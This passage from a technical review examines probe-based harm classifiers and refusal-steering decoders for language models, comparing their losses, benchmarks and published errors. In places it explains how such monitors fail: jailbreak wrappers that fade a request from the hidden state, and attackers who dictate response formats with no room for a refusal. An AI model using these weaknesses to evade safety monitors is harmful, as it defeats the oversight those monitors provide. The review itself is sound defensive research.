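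With equal weights, the harmful response pulls the opening's score up twenty times as hard as the harmless response pulls it down, so the score climbs until the two pulls balance at 50%. With softmax weights, the harmless response's pull is more than five times as strong as the harmful one's, so the score stays low. Softmax weighting also penalizes false alarms, because any token in a harmless response that the probe confidently scores as harmful gets most of the weight.

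Cunningham and colleagues treat the 50% as an error because the opening is harmless. For a value probe, 50% would be correct, since half of the responses with this opening turn out harmful. Their loss is therefore suited to stopping a response, but less clearly suited to choosing between two continuations before any harm has appeared. Probes trained with this kind of loss still seem to predict later harm to some extent. SingProbe uses a similar loss, and its scores on harmless openings rose with the share of unsafe continuations, so its developers could use them to prune risky branches.

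Averaging also reduces false alarms. If one high score is enough to stop a response, a long response has many chances to trigger a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, 26% of harmless 300-token responses would trigger one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but long responses would still trigger more false alarms than short ones. Averaging over 16 tokens greatly weakens an isolated spike. One logit of 12 among fifteen of −3 gives an average of −2.1, or an 11% probability of harm. When running the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a single stored number.

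Averaging delays detection. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when harm begins, the 16-token average needs eight tokens to reach zero. Averaging also shrinks the score differences that steering depends on. Two candidates for the next token share the other fifteen logits in the window, so their averaged scores differ by only a sixteenth of the original gap. Their ranking stays the same, but both scores would often fall on the same side of a fixed threshold.

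Cunningham and colleagues tested weighting and averaging on about 7,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers who wrote these attempts had contributed nothing to the training data. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither technique, less often when either was used, and least often when both were.

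The SingProbe team sees a weakness in this loss at the start of training, when high scores are mostly accidental. Suppose four tokens of a harmful response have logits of 0 and one token in its harmless opening happens to have a logit of 3. That token gets 83% of the weight, and training pushes it further in the wrong direction. SingProbe therefore computes its weights from the predicted probabilities $p_t$ and strengthens them gradually:

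$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{\beta\, p_t}{T}\right), \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{std}(p)}{\kappa}\right)$$

The standard deviation is taken over all tokens in the training batch, and $\kappa$ is a constant. While the predictions barely differ, $\beta$ is near zero and all tokens count about equally. A single high prediction among thousands of tokens hardly changes this. Later in training, the temperature $T$ affects how little a response's opening tokens count. Because $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, no token can outweigh another by more than a factor of $e^{1/T}$, which is 2.7 at $T = 1$ and about 22,000 at $T = 0.1$.

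Alibaba's *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds assumptions about the timing of harm into the loss. It labels the first ten tokens of every response harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, one penalty discourages the score from fluctuating and a second discourages it from falling. (The printed formula for the second appears to penalize rises instead, presumably because of a sign error.) These assumptions suit a system that stops at the first sign of harm, after which nothing can make the response safe again. They suit steering less well, because a steered response may recover after a bad start. The loss also trains the probe to score all of the first ten tokens as harmless, though a model often commits to refusing or complying within them.

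### Which layers, and how large a probe

RDS and SafeSteer read only the last layer, which seems to be nearly enough for detecting familiar kinds of harm. SingProbe compared probes that read one, two, three, five or eight layers, with everything else unchanged. The AUC for harmful responses ranged only from 0.9648, with the last layer alone, to 0.9684. On streaming tests, three layers scored 0.9823 and one layer scored 0.9767. Extra layers helped more with detecting false statements, SingProbe's other task, where the AUC rose from 0.7750 with one layer to 0.7988 with eight. SingProbe settled on three layers, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the network.

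Cunningham and colleagues found that the number of layers mattered more. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and more often against every version that read fewer layers. The two findings are compatible because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so two probes can have almost the same AUC and still differ considerably at the very strict threshold needed for a 0.1% refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues also used a purely linear probe, while SingProbe puts an attention block before its linear classifier and may therefore extract more from a single layer.

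ShieldHead also did better with a more complex classifier. It reads only the language model's last layer, through a small neural network. Its F1 was about five percentage points higher when that network had five layers instead of one, and adding more than five did not improve it further. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the hidden state lacks the information.

Kelp adds a memory to its 20-million-parameter classifier, which carries a summary of the earlier hidden states from token to token and computes at each step how much of it to overwrite. On responses to WildGuard prompts, a simple probe trained on whole-response labels had an F1 of 0.50 when any single flagged token counted as a detection. Adding only the memory raised F1 to 0.51, adding only the new loss lowered it to 0.41, and adding both raised it to 0.83. When only the last token counted, the memory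 raised F1 from 0.24 to 0.84, but without the new loss the classifier still gave too many wrong verdicts at earlier tokens.

Li and colleagues also trained Kelp for one model on responses written by other models. It usually performed slightly worse than when trained on the model's own responses. For Qwen3-8B, text from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, while text from Llama-3.1-8B worked notably worse, especially for token-by-token detection. Mixing several sources narrowed the gap. Other models' responses are therefore a reasonable starting point, but a team that can sample and label its own model's responses has good reason to do so.

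### Detection on familiar kinds of data

Published probes usually differ in their data, model and classifier size as well as their loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The SingProbe team trained four probes with the same data, architecture and language model (Ling-3.0-flash), changing only the loss. Their "Kelp" probe therefore has Kelp's loss but not its memory.

The team wrote harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, then paired the harmful ones with both harmful answers and refusals. To do well on this data, a probe has to use the response as well as the request, whereas a probe trained on prompts alone can rely on recognising harmful requests.

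For the main test, the team ran finished responses from eight benchmarks through the model and rated each response by its highest token score. For the timing tests, they used token AUC, the probability that a random token from the harmful part of a response scores higher than a random harmless token.

| Loss or model | Response F1 (eight benchmarks) | Token AUC (SingStreamBench) | Token AUC (average of three test sets) |
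|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.8535 | 0.9175 | 0.9228 |
| Kelp | 0.8630 | 0.9090 | 0.9193 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.8652 | 0.9533 | 0.9478 |
| SingProbe | 0.8728 | 0.9599 | 0.9481 |
| Best Qwen3Guard model | 0.8604 | 0.8896 | 0.8988 |

All four probes can compete with guard models of several billion parameters. Concentrating the loss on suspicious tokens clearly helps to locate harm, since either weighted loss raises the average token AUC from 0.923 to 0.948. The evidence for SingProbe's refinement is much weaker. It scores higher than the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss on five of the eight response benchmarks and lower on three, and the average token AUCs differ by 0.0003. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a single training run. In the streaming tests, Kelp's loss is the best of the four at separating harmful from harmless responses, with an AUC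 of 0.9912, but the worst at finding where the harm begins.

The team built the SingStreamBench benchmark because ordinary safety datasets are poor tests of timing. Most unsafe responses in those datasets turn harmful near the beginning, so a classifier that only recognises harmful requests appears to detect harmful output promptly. The benchmark has six tiers.

| Tier | Prompt | Response | Correct behaviour |
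|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary detection |
| 1 | Harmful | Refusal | Stay silent |
| 2 | Original | Harmless opening, continued harmlessly | Stay silent |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then harm | Flag only once the harm begins |
| 4 | Background text added | Original harmful response | Flag the response despite the extra context |
| 5 | Several questions, one of them harmful | Harmless answers, then harm | Flag only once the harm begins |

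Tier 1 would be a hard test for a probe like that of RDS, which places the opening of a refusal on the harmful side. For the other tiers, a language model read each response one sentence at a time, along with all the preceding text, and marked the first sentence that made the text unsafe. This avoids FineHarm's problem of judging words in isolation. People then checked the 210 examples in the core set. A larger version has 2,428. Some of the original material comes from public datasets such as BeaverTails and WildGuard, and SingProbe was trained on the official training portions of public safety datasets, so the probe may have seen similar subject matter before, although the structure of the tests is new to it.

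A steering method has to compare two possible next tokens after the same text. Token AUC is based on comparisons between tokens at different points and in different responses, so even a perfect score would not show that the probe can compare those two options.

False alarms were rare on everyday tasks. SingProbe flagged 0.01% of Ling-3.0-flash's responses to questions from five collections of mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. Training with the plain loss worked equally well, so these tasks are probably too far from anything dangerous to show a difference between the methods. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects are harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their fine-tuned guard models did, though all had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

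Scores fell when the models wrote their own answers to harmful and borderline prompts. SingProbe's F1 on Ling-3.0-flash was 0.6452, down from 0.8728 on prepared responses. These new answers had no correct labels, so the team scored each of four detectors against the majority vote of the other three. SingProbe still scored highest, ahead of a guard model with 0.5964.

Most of that fall may come from harmful responses being rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If half of all responses are harmful, its F1 is about 0.88. If only 3% are harmful, nearly half of the same detector's flags are false alarms and its F1 is about 0.65.

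On the smaller model, Ling-3.0-tiny, SingProbe had an F1 of 0.4726, the lowest of the four detectors. Rarity cannot explain this result, because all four judged the same answers. On prepared responses, the smaller model's probe had scored only two points below the larger model's. A probe that scores well on text written by other models may therefore not work on text written by its own model.

### Requests that look unfamiliar

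Probes can easily reach high accuracy on data similar to their training data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) reached an F1 of 99.1% on the WildJailbreak dataset with a small neural network that reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But they trained and tested it on separate parts of the same dataset and left out the adversarial prompts, which disguise the request.

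*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on data from outside their training sources. The researchers trained the probes on the hidden state after the prompt, using harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out examples from the same sources. They then tested the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained with BeaverTails recognised 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, while the one trained with ForbiddenQuestions recognised 15% and 8%. Larger models did not help, and the corresponding probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama recognised fewer than 1% of the requests in either collection.

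The probes had apparently learned surface patterns in the datasets. A classifier that counts words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate on most of the familiar data. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. Individual words also misled the probes, which classified 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful.

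When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models themselves answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so the information was available in the network but the probes failed to use it. Changing the layer or the classifier did not prevent superficial learning, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it is inherent to probing. They call for better training and evaluation but do not offer a specific remedy.

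That conclusion is too strong. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, with different data and a slightly different classifier. Those probes recognised more than 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench without training on either. One of the models was again Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' training sets had at most 500 examples from each source, and their harmless and harmful examples differed in format as well as content, which made it easy for probes to learn a shortcut. The warning applies most directly to probes trained in the same way, such as SafeSteer's, and less to the RDS probe, which was trained on matched questions.

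Doda's probes had a different weakness. He compared how well they detected harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play, obfuscation or misleading instructions. The table also gives the false-alarm rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

| Share of prompts flagged | OLMo3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
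| Same requests in jailbreak wrapping | 63.6% | 72.2% | 86.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts (false alarms) | 36.0% | 23.0% | 32.5% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but it would also raise more false alarms, which are already too frequent. Enlarging the probe did not consistently improve detection either. The probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers, and Doda tried up to 1,024. At 1,024, detection rose by six points for Llama and by less than one for Mistral, but fell by eight for OLMo3.

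Doda's explanation is that the harmful request is visible earlier in the prompt but has faded from the hidden state by the last token. In every missed jailbreak where he could locate the original request, the same probe gave a high score at the request itself. But a high score in the middle of a prompt is weak evidence by itself, because taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged all of the harmless XSTest prompts as well as all of the jailbreaks.

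One would expect this from a probe that was not trained on those positions, because its loss does not penalise false alarms in the middle of a prompt. SingProbe also takes the highest score over all tokens, but it rarely raises false alarms on everyday tasks because its loss covers every token of the response. RDS and SafeSteer are more like the failing probe, because they apply probes trained on prompts throughout the response.

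The remedy that Doda tried looks at the whole sequence of hidden states. He reduced each state to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, simple statistical models of sequences, to plain harmful prompts and to harmless ones. The score of a new prompt $z_{1:T}$ is the difference in fit per token:

$$s(z_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{T}\bigl[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\bigr]$$

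This method detected 97% to 98% of jailbreaks, although its training data contained none. False alarms on XSTest fell to between 6% and 15%. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. He leaves open how well it would work when jailbreaks differ in length or an attacker adapts to it.

Both of these studies test probes on prompts, so neither shows that a probe trained on responses would fail in the same way. There are reasons to expect it to do better. Even when a request is disguised, the answer often has to be explicit to be useful, and Chua and colleagues found a signal of harm in the response even when a jailbreak had suppressed it in the prompt. The 1.4% attack success rate against Cunningham and colleagues' best probe was also measured on attacks by people whose work was not in the training data. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and someone who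 can observe a probe's decisions may search for wording that keeps its score low.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system they built for deployment against live attackers. A probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned guard model, and the system then combines the logits from both. In roughly 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The guard model contributed to that result, so the result does not measure how well the probe would have resisted attacks alone.

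## Re-ranking candidate tokens by the probe's score

RDS and SafeSteer take a short list of possible next tokens from the language model and choose among them using only the probe's score. A token's probability only determines whether it gets onto the list, so a listed token with probability 0.70 has no advantage over one with probability 0.03. Both methods favour tokens with high scores because their probes tend to score refusals above compliant answers. They differ in how they compute the look-ahead and in whether they take the highest-scoring candidate or draw one at random.

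### The RDS loop

Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Root Defense Strategies*, the conference version of the RDS paper, describe this procedure:

1. The model processes the prompt. Its last-layer hidden state at the final prompt token is $h_0$.
2. The model turns the current state $h_{i-1}$ into probabilities, and RDS keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
3. For each candidate $c$, a draft head predicts the hidden state that would follow: $h_i^c = \mathrm{EAGLE\_Head}(h_{i-1}, e_c)$. Here $e_c$ is the candidate's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the network's input.
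4. The probe scores each predicted state.
5. RDS appends the candidate with the highest score and repeats the process from that candidate's state.

The earlier toy model gave "Sure", "I", "As" and "banana" probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Suppose the probe scores "Sure" at 0.5, "I" at 2.0 and "As" at 2.2. RDS then picks "I" with $k = 2$ and "As" with $k = 3$, although the model itself would start with "As" only 3% of the time.

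The draft head comes from *EAGLE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it to speed up generation. It replaces the model's full stack of layers with one fully connected layer and one transformer layer, which together have 0.24 billion parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model. The head suits look-ahead well because it takes the next token as an input, and the next hidden state depends on that token. After "I", for example, "am" and "always" lead to different states. To score ten candidates, RDS only has to run the head on each one.

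### Does the full model check the draft?

In EAGLE itself, the draft head proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. If the head gave a token probability $\hat p$ and the full model gives it $p$, the full model accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/\hat p)$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement using a formula that ensures the final text has exactly the same distribution as text from the full model alone.

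RDS cannot use this check unchanged, because the check would undo the steering. In the toy example with $k = 2$, the probe always picks "I", so $\hat p = 1$. The full model gives "I" a probability of 0.26, so the check would reject it 74% of the time and usually replace it with "Sure". Responses would start with "Sure" 70% of the time, as they did without the probe.

The RDS paper describes no verification step. It summarises the whole process as $x_N = \mathrm{Draft\_Model}(h_0)$, where $x_N$ is the output. Taken literally, this formula means the full model processes the prompt and the draft head generates everything after it. The reported speed is consistent with this interpretation, because RDS generates more tokens per second than the unprotected model, which it could not do if it ran the full model once for every token. The full model might instead recompute the states of several drafted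 tokens at once without rejecting any, but the paper does not mention this.

If the literal reading is right, errors should accumulate. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the full model accepted a drafted token. For Vicuna-7B with greedy decoding, the rate was 79% when the head worked from true hidden states and 67% when four of its inputs were its own earlier predictions, the most they tested. If the head generated a 100-token answer alone, nearly all its inputs would be predictions. Yet the quality ratings for RDS stayed close to those of the original models, which is surprising if the full model never processed the text, so the full model may do more than the paper describes.

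RDS also applies the draft head to tokens unlike those it was trained on. The head learned to predict the states that follow tokens in real dialogues, but some candidates are improbable, such as "I'm sorry" in the middle of a compliant answer. Zeng and colleagues do not report how accurate its predictions are in such cases, but they tested a variant that computes every look-ahead with the full model. That variant was slightly safer on the two models where a difference was possible, so using the draft head seems to make RDS slightly less safe.

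### How much safer RDS made the models

The main test used harmful requests from HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Llama Guard, a safety classifier built on Llama 2, checked whether the answers complied with the requests. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | No defence | RDS | RDS, full look-ahead | Best competing defence |
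|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 42.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Vicuna-13B (2023) | 28.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B (2024) | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The large reductions come from the two Vicuna models, which are old and had little safety training. The other models rarely complied even without a defence, and on each of them at least one competing defence also cut compliance to zero. RDS leads on Vicuna-7B only because of HEx-PHI, where it let through 16% of requests, compared with 21% for SafeDecoding. On the other two collections, both methods let none through. The stronger argument for RDS is that it refused far fewer harmless requests than SafeDecoding.

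The way Zeng and colleagues counted may also favour RDS. They generated five answers to each request, and the 2024 version of the paper counts a request as harmful if any of the five complied. This rule raises the figures considerably. Vicuna-7B, which complied with five of the 100 harmful questions in the pilot study, complied with 19 of them when Zeng and colleagues applied the five-answer rule. (For Llama 3 the figures go the wrong way, from nine to zero, so the two tests must have differed in some other respect, or one of the figures is wrong.)

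As printed, however, the RDS rule is deterministic. It takes the top $k$ tokens and picks the one with the highest score, so five runs on the same request should give the same answer. The unprotected model therefore has five chances to produce a harmful answer, while RDS has one. If 42.3% of requests drew at least one harmful answer in five, the share of individual answers that were harmful could be as low as 8.5%. For a deterministic RDS that share would be 5.3%, so the true improvement per answer is a fall to 5.3% from somewhere between 8.5% and 42.3%. RDS's 1.7-point lead over SafeDecoding could disappear if SafeDecoding's five answers varied.

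The Vicuna-13B baseline has a separate problem, probably a copying error. In the conference version, its undefended results on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are 22% and 16%, identical to those for Vicuna-7B. Two competing defences show the same duplication. The 2024 version gives 10% and 3% for Vicuna-13B, which would lower its average from 28.0% to 19.7%. RDS would still have reduced harmful compliance substantially, but by less than the published table shows.

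A more serious gap is that the main results cover only plain harmful requests. The paper presents RDS as a defence against jailbreaks, but none of these requests is disguised with machine-optimised suffixes, role play or other methods. The results show that re-ranking can make a weakly trained model refuse requests that better trained models already refuse. SafeSteer's experiments come closer to testing an attack.

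### SafeSteer's look-ahead and sampling

SafeSteer computes its look-aheads with the model itself, using the key-value cache. This avoids the draft head's errors and makes it clear which network writes the text.

Because SafeSteer samples from the softmax of the scores, it would still start with "Sure" 18% of the time in the earlier example, whereas RDS never would. Sampling keeps some variety in the answers, but it can pick a bad token even when the ranking is good.

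It also makes the size of the scores important. Doubling every score would leave RDS's choice unchanged but would raise SafeSteer's probability of "I" from 0.82 to 0.95. The scale comes from a logistic regression that Zeng and colleagues fitted to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and nothing in that fit makes it suitable for choosing tokens. The published formula has no adjustable multiplier that would let a developer choose how strongly the probe steers.

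### A vector for harm in images

Models that accept images have a weakness that re-ranking alone may not fix. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may answer "How to make this product?" next to a picture of one. To investigate why, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, replaced the image in each request with a caption and trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of these text-only versions to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, the classifiers were about 90% accurate on new text requests. On the versions with images, the classifiers labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

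The size of this shift was related to whether an attack worked. When a request got past the model's safety training, the shift caused by the image was closely aligned with the direction from unsafe to safe text, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When an attack failed, the similarity was below 0.2. Even a blank image moved the states towards "safe".

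SafeSteer tries to correct for this with a steering vector. Zeng and colleagues average the prefill states of two groups of harmful inputs. In the group they call SD, the harm is in a picture made by an image generator. In the group they call CB, it is in the text, and the picture is blank. They print the vector and its use as

$$\mu = \mu_{SD} - \mu_{CB}, \qquad \alpha = \lVert h_0 - \mu_{CB} \rVert, \qquad \bar h_0 = h_0 + \alpha\mu$$

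and apply it only when the method classifies the input as harmful. The purpose is to make image-borne harm look like text-borne harm, so that the model is likelier to consider refusing and the probe has a refusal to choose.

The printed vector seems to point the wrong way. It runs from the text average to the image average, so adding it moves an image attack further from the text-borne harm it should resemble. In a one-dimensional example with harmless inputs at 0, image-borne harm at 6 and text-borne harm at 10, $\mu = 6 - 10 = -4$. An image attack at 6 has $\alpha = 4$, its distance to the text average, so the formula moves it to $6 + 4 \times (-4) = -10$, well past the harmless inputs. Reversing the sign moves it in the right direction but much too far, to 22. Also rescaling the vector to length 1 moves the attack to exactly 10. Zeng and colleagues may have intended this, since using the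 distance as the strength makes sense only for a vector of length 1.

Two related methods use the opposite sign. ShiftDC (Zou and colleagues) computes the image state minus the text state for each request and subtracts the part along the safety direction. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) adds the text state minus the image state. That paper also has a sign error, since a later formula subtracts the vector that the derivation says to add. Such errors can easily get into a paper without being in the code. SafeSteer's ablations suggest that this happened there too, since the vector made every tested model safer on average. The SafeSteer paper doesn't report a direct test that runs the method with both signs.

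Two other features may limit the vector, whatever its sign. First, SafeSteer applies it only to inputs it already recognises as harmful, but the image attacks that most need correction look harmless. Second, both groups used to compute the vector contain an image. If a blank image alone makes a request look safer, that part of the shift appears in both averages and cancels when they are subtracted, so the vector cannot correct it.

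The paper is also unclear about which layers the vector changes. If the vector changes only the last layer's output at the end of the prompt, it can directly influence only the first token of the response, because later tokens use cached keys and values computed before the change. A change in earlier layers would enter the cache and could affect the whole response.

### SafeSteer's results and the 33.4% claim

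Zeng and colleagues tested SafeSteer on LLaVA-1.5 (2023), Qwen2.5-VL (2025) and Qwen3-VL (2025), three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tests included FigStep, an attack that writes a harmful instruction into an image and asks the model to answer it item by item. They also included MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 kinds of misuse, with the harm in generated pictures, in text inside an image, or in both. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, except on MM-SafetyBench, which has its own instructions for a judge.

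| Attack success rate | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, no defence | 42.80% | 35.20% | 12.60% |
| FigStep, SafeSteer | 23.40% | 1.80% | 0.60% |
| MM-SafetyBench, no defence | 37.62% | 15.13% | 2.73% |
| MM-SafetyBench, SafeSteer | 30.37% | 1.75% | 0.69% |
| VLGuard unsafe images, no defence | 15.38% | 3.85% | 1.36% |
| VLGuard unsafe images, SafeSteer | 8.60% | 0.90% | 0.23% |

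The results for Qwen2.5-VL are impressive, particularly on FigStep, where the best competing defence reached only 14.6%. None of the probe's training data came from FigStep. MM-SafetyBench is a less independent test because the harmful training examples came from its "illegal activity" category. Zeng and colleagues excluded that category from the evaluation, but the remaining categories use the same image formats.

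SafeSteer was much less effective on LLaVA-1.5, where almost a third of the MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded. ECSO did better, with 26.59% of attacks succeeding. ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the model judges it unsafe, replaces the image with a text description and tries again.

In both the abstract of the SafeSteer paper and the conference record, Zeng and colleagues report that the method improves safety "by up to 33.40%". This figure is the 33.4-point drop in attack success rate on FigStep for Qwen2.5-VL alone, from 35.2% to 1.8%. In the results section they call it an average improvement over the baselines, but it is not an average of the published results. Across all three models, the mean drop is 21.6 points on FigStep and 7.6 points on MM-SafetyBench. With the two VLGuard tests of unsafe inputs included, the mean drop across all twelve comparisons with the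 undefended models is 8.4 points. This average is small largely because several undefended rates were already low, so it understates the share of remaining attacks that SafeSteer stopped.

The tests capped every answer at 128 tokens, so an answer that refused or stalled for the first hundred words and then complied would have counted as safe.

### Separating the probe from the vector

To see which component was responsible, Zeng and colleagues removed the probe, the vector, or both, and repeated the MM-SafetyBench test.

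| Attack success rate | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.62% | 15.13% | 2.73% |
| Vector only | 35.09% | 2.65% | 2.50% |
| Probe only | 35.55% | 2.50% | 2.62% |
| Both | 30.37% | 1.75% | 0.69% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, either component alone achieved most of the improvement, and the other added little. On LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, each did little alone, but the two together did more than the sum of their separate effects. On LLaVA-1.5, the separate falls were 2.5 and 2.1 points, and the combined fall was 7.3. One would expect this pattern if the vector brings refusals into the top $k$ and the probe then selects them, since neither step helps much without the other. On Qwen3-VL, the pattern rests on differences of only about two percentage points.

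The Qwen2.5-VL column is inconsistent. For attacks with text inside an image, the paper prints 11.39% in three of the four rows, which describe different systems. If that figure is correct, the averages for the vector alone and the probe alone should be about 5.7% and 5.2%, roughly double the printed ones. If the printed averages are correct, the repeated figure is a copying error. Either way, each component alone removed at least 60% of the successful attacks on this model.

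Zeng and colleagues assign harmful text to the probe and harmful images to the vector, but their detailed results do not support such a clear division. With harmful images, removing the vector from Qwen2.5-VL's defence raised the attack success rate from 2.16% to 3.11%, while removing the probe instead raised it to 4.14%. With harmful text, removing the probe raised the rate only from 1.21% to 1.55%. For LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate on text was slightly higher with the probe alone (21.99%) than with no defence (21.05%).

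That last result is puzzling because LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, and RDS produced a large improvement on Vicuna-7B with almost the same kind of probe. The requests and judges differed, LLaVA-1.5 had further training on images, and even the text-based attacks on it included a blank image. The selection rule may also have contributed, since RDS always picks the highest-scoring candidate while SafeSteer often samples a lower-scoring one.

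### When no refusal is among the candidates

In both papers, Zeng and colleagues concede that re-ranking depends on finding a refusal among the top $k$ tokens. If there isn't one, SafeSteer chooses somewhat safer words at each step to try to make the sentence gradually less harmful.

Re-ranking can produce a refusal only if one is among the $k$ most probable tokens. The assumption that one will be available draws on work by Xu and colleagues, who observed that the probability of a refusal stays above zero under several jailbreaks. That isn't enough for re-ranking, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Xu and colleagues did find refusal openings among the top $k$ in their Vicuna-7B example, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

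Neither the RDS paper nor the SafeSteer paper reports that frequency, although a researcher could easily measure it by running each harmful request through the unmodified model and recording how highly the best refusal opening ranks. Without this measurement, the cause of a failure is unclear. For example, Vicuna-7B still complied with 12% of HEx-PHI requests under RDS with full look-aheads. The candidates may have included no refusal, which would require a larger $k$ or a change to the model's hidden states, or the probe may have scored the refusal too low, which would require a better probe.

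The causes are hard to tell apart for LLaVA-1.5. Refusals may rarely appear among its candidate tokens, and Zou and colleagues' results suggest that this depends heavily on the subject. They count an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, LLaVA-1.5 answered 49.2% of MM-SafetyBench requests given as text, but the average was only 22% across the eight scenarios reported separately. If all 13 scenarios count equally, the other five (political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice) must average about 92%. A model may not have learned to refuse such requests, which would leave the probe no refusal to promote. SafeSteer's evaluation used a different judge, so this can explain only part of its result.

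Other results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 can refuse much more often than it did under SafeSteer. ShiftDC, which uses no probe, reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks on the model from 62.4% to 8.5% by the same refusal-phrase measure. Liu and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15%, as judged by Llama 3.1, in a test that paired harmful text with harmless images. Both methods compute a separate correction for each request, whereas SafeSteer uses one average direction. The methods can't be ranked directly because the tests and judges differed, but the large effects suggest that LLaVA-1.5 has a suppressed ability to refuse many harmful requests, and that a better vector could give the probe safer candidate tokens to choose from.

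The available candidates also change as the response grows. "I'm sorry" is a natural candidate for the first words, but an unlikely one after "Sure, here are the steps: 1." By then, re-ranking usually has to rely on smaller changes, such as the "not advisable" that redirected RDS's answer about stealing a car. An attacker could exploit this by dictating how the response must begin, or by demanding a format with no natural place for a refusal. Such an attack could succeed even if the probe's scores were accurate. FigStep's request for an itemised answer is a mild version of this attack, and SafeSteer defended against it well on both Qwen models but poorly on LLaVA-1.5. Neither paper tests an attacker who knows that a probe is re-ranking the candidates and designs the prompt accordingly.

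### How many candidates to consider

At $k = 1$, there is only one candidate, so the probe has no influence. Increasing $k$ gives a missing refusal a better chance of becoming a candidate, but it also admits less probable tokens, whose low probability no longer reduces their chance of being chosen. If "banana" scored 1.0 in the toy example, SafeSteer with $k = 4$ would start the response with "banana" 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for the unmodified model.

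Sampling creates another problem, because each added candidate lowers the probability of the others. Suppose one candidate is a refusal with a score of 2.0, and all the others lead towards compliance and score 0.5.

| Candidates ($k$) | SafeSteer's chance of choosing the refusal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 19% |

RDS would choose the refusal every time in this example, but long lists can make it less reliable. A probe's scores contain errors, and with more candidates, it is more likely that one of them gets a high score by accident. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of twenty is 1.9. A longer list can therefore cause RDS to miss a refusal that would score only slightly above the rest without these errors.

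Zeng and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 5 to 20 for SafeSteer and found that safety was best when $k$ was small. They attribute this to the Qwen models' safety training, which already places safe tokens near the top. That explains why a short list is enough, but not why a longer one is worse. The dilution in the table may be the reason, since once the refusal is on the list, each additional candidate competes with it. For a model with weaker safety training, whose refusals rank lower, the best $k$ could be considerably larger. The RDS paper does not report its value of $k$, so its results on Vicuna cannot show whether this is true.

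## Combining the probe's score with the model's own probabilities

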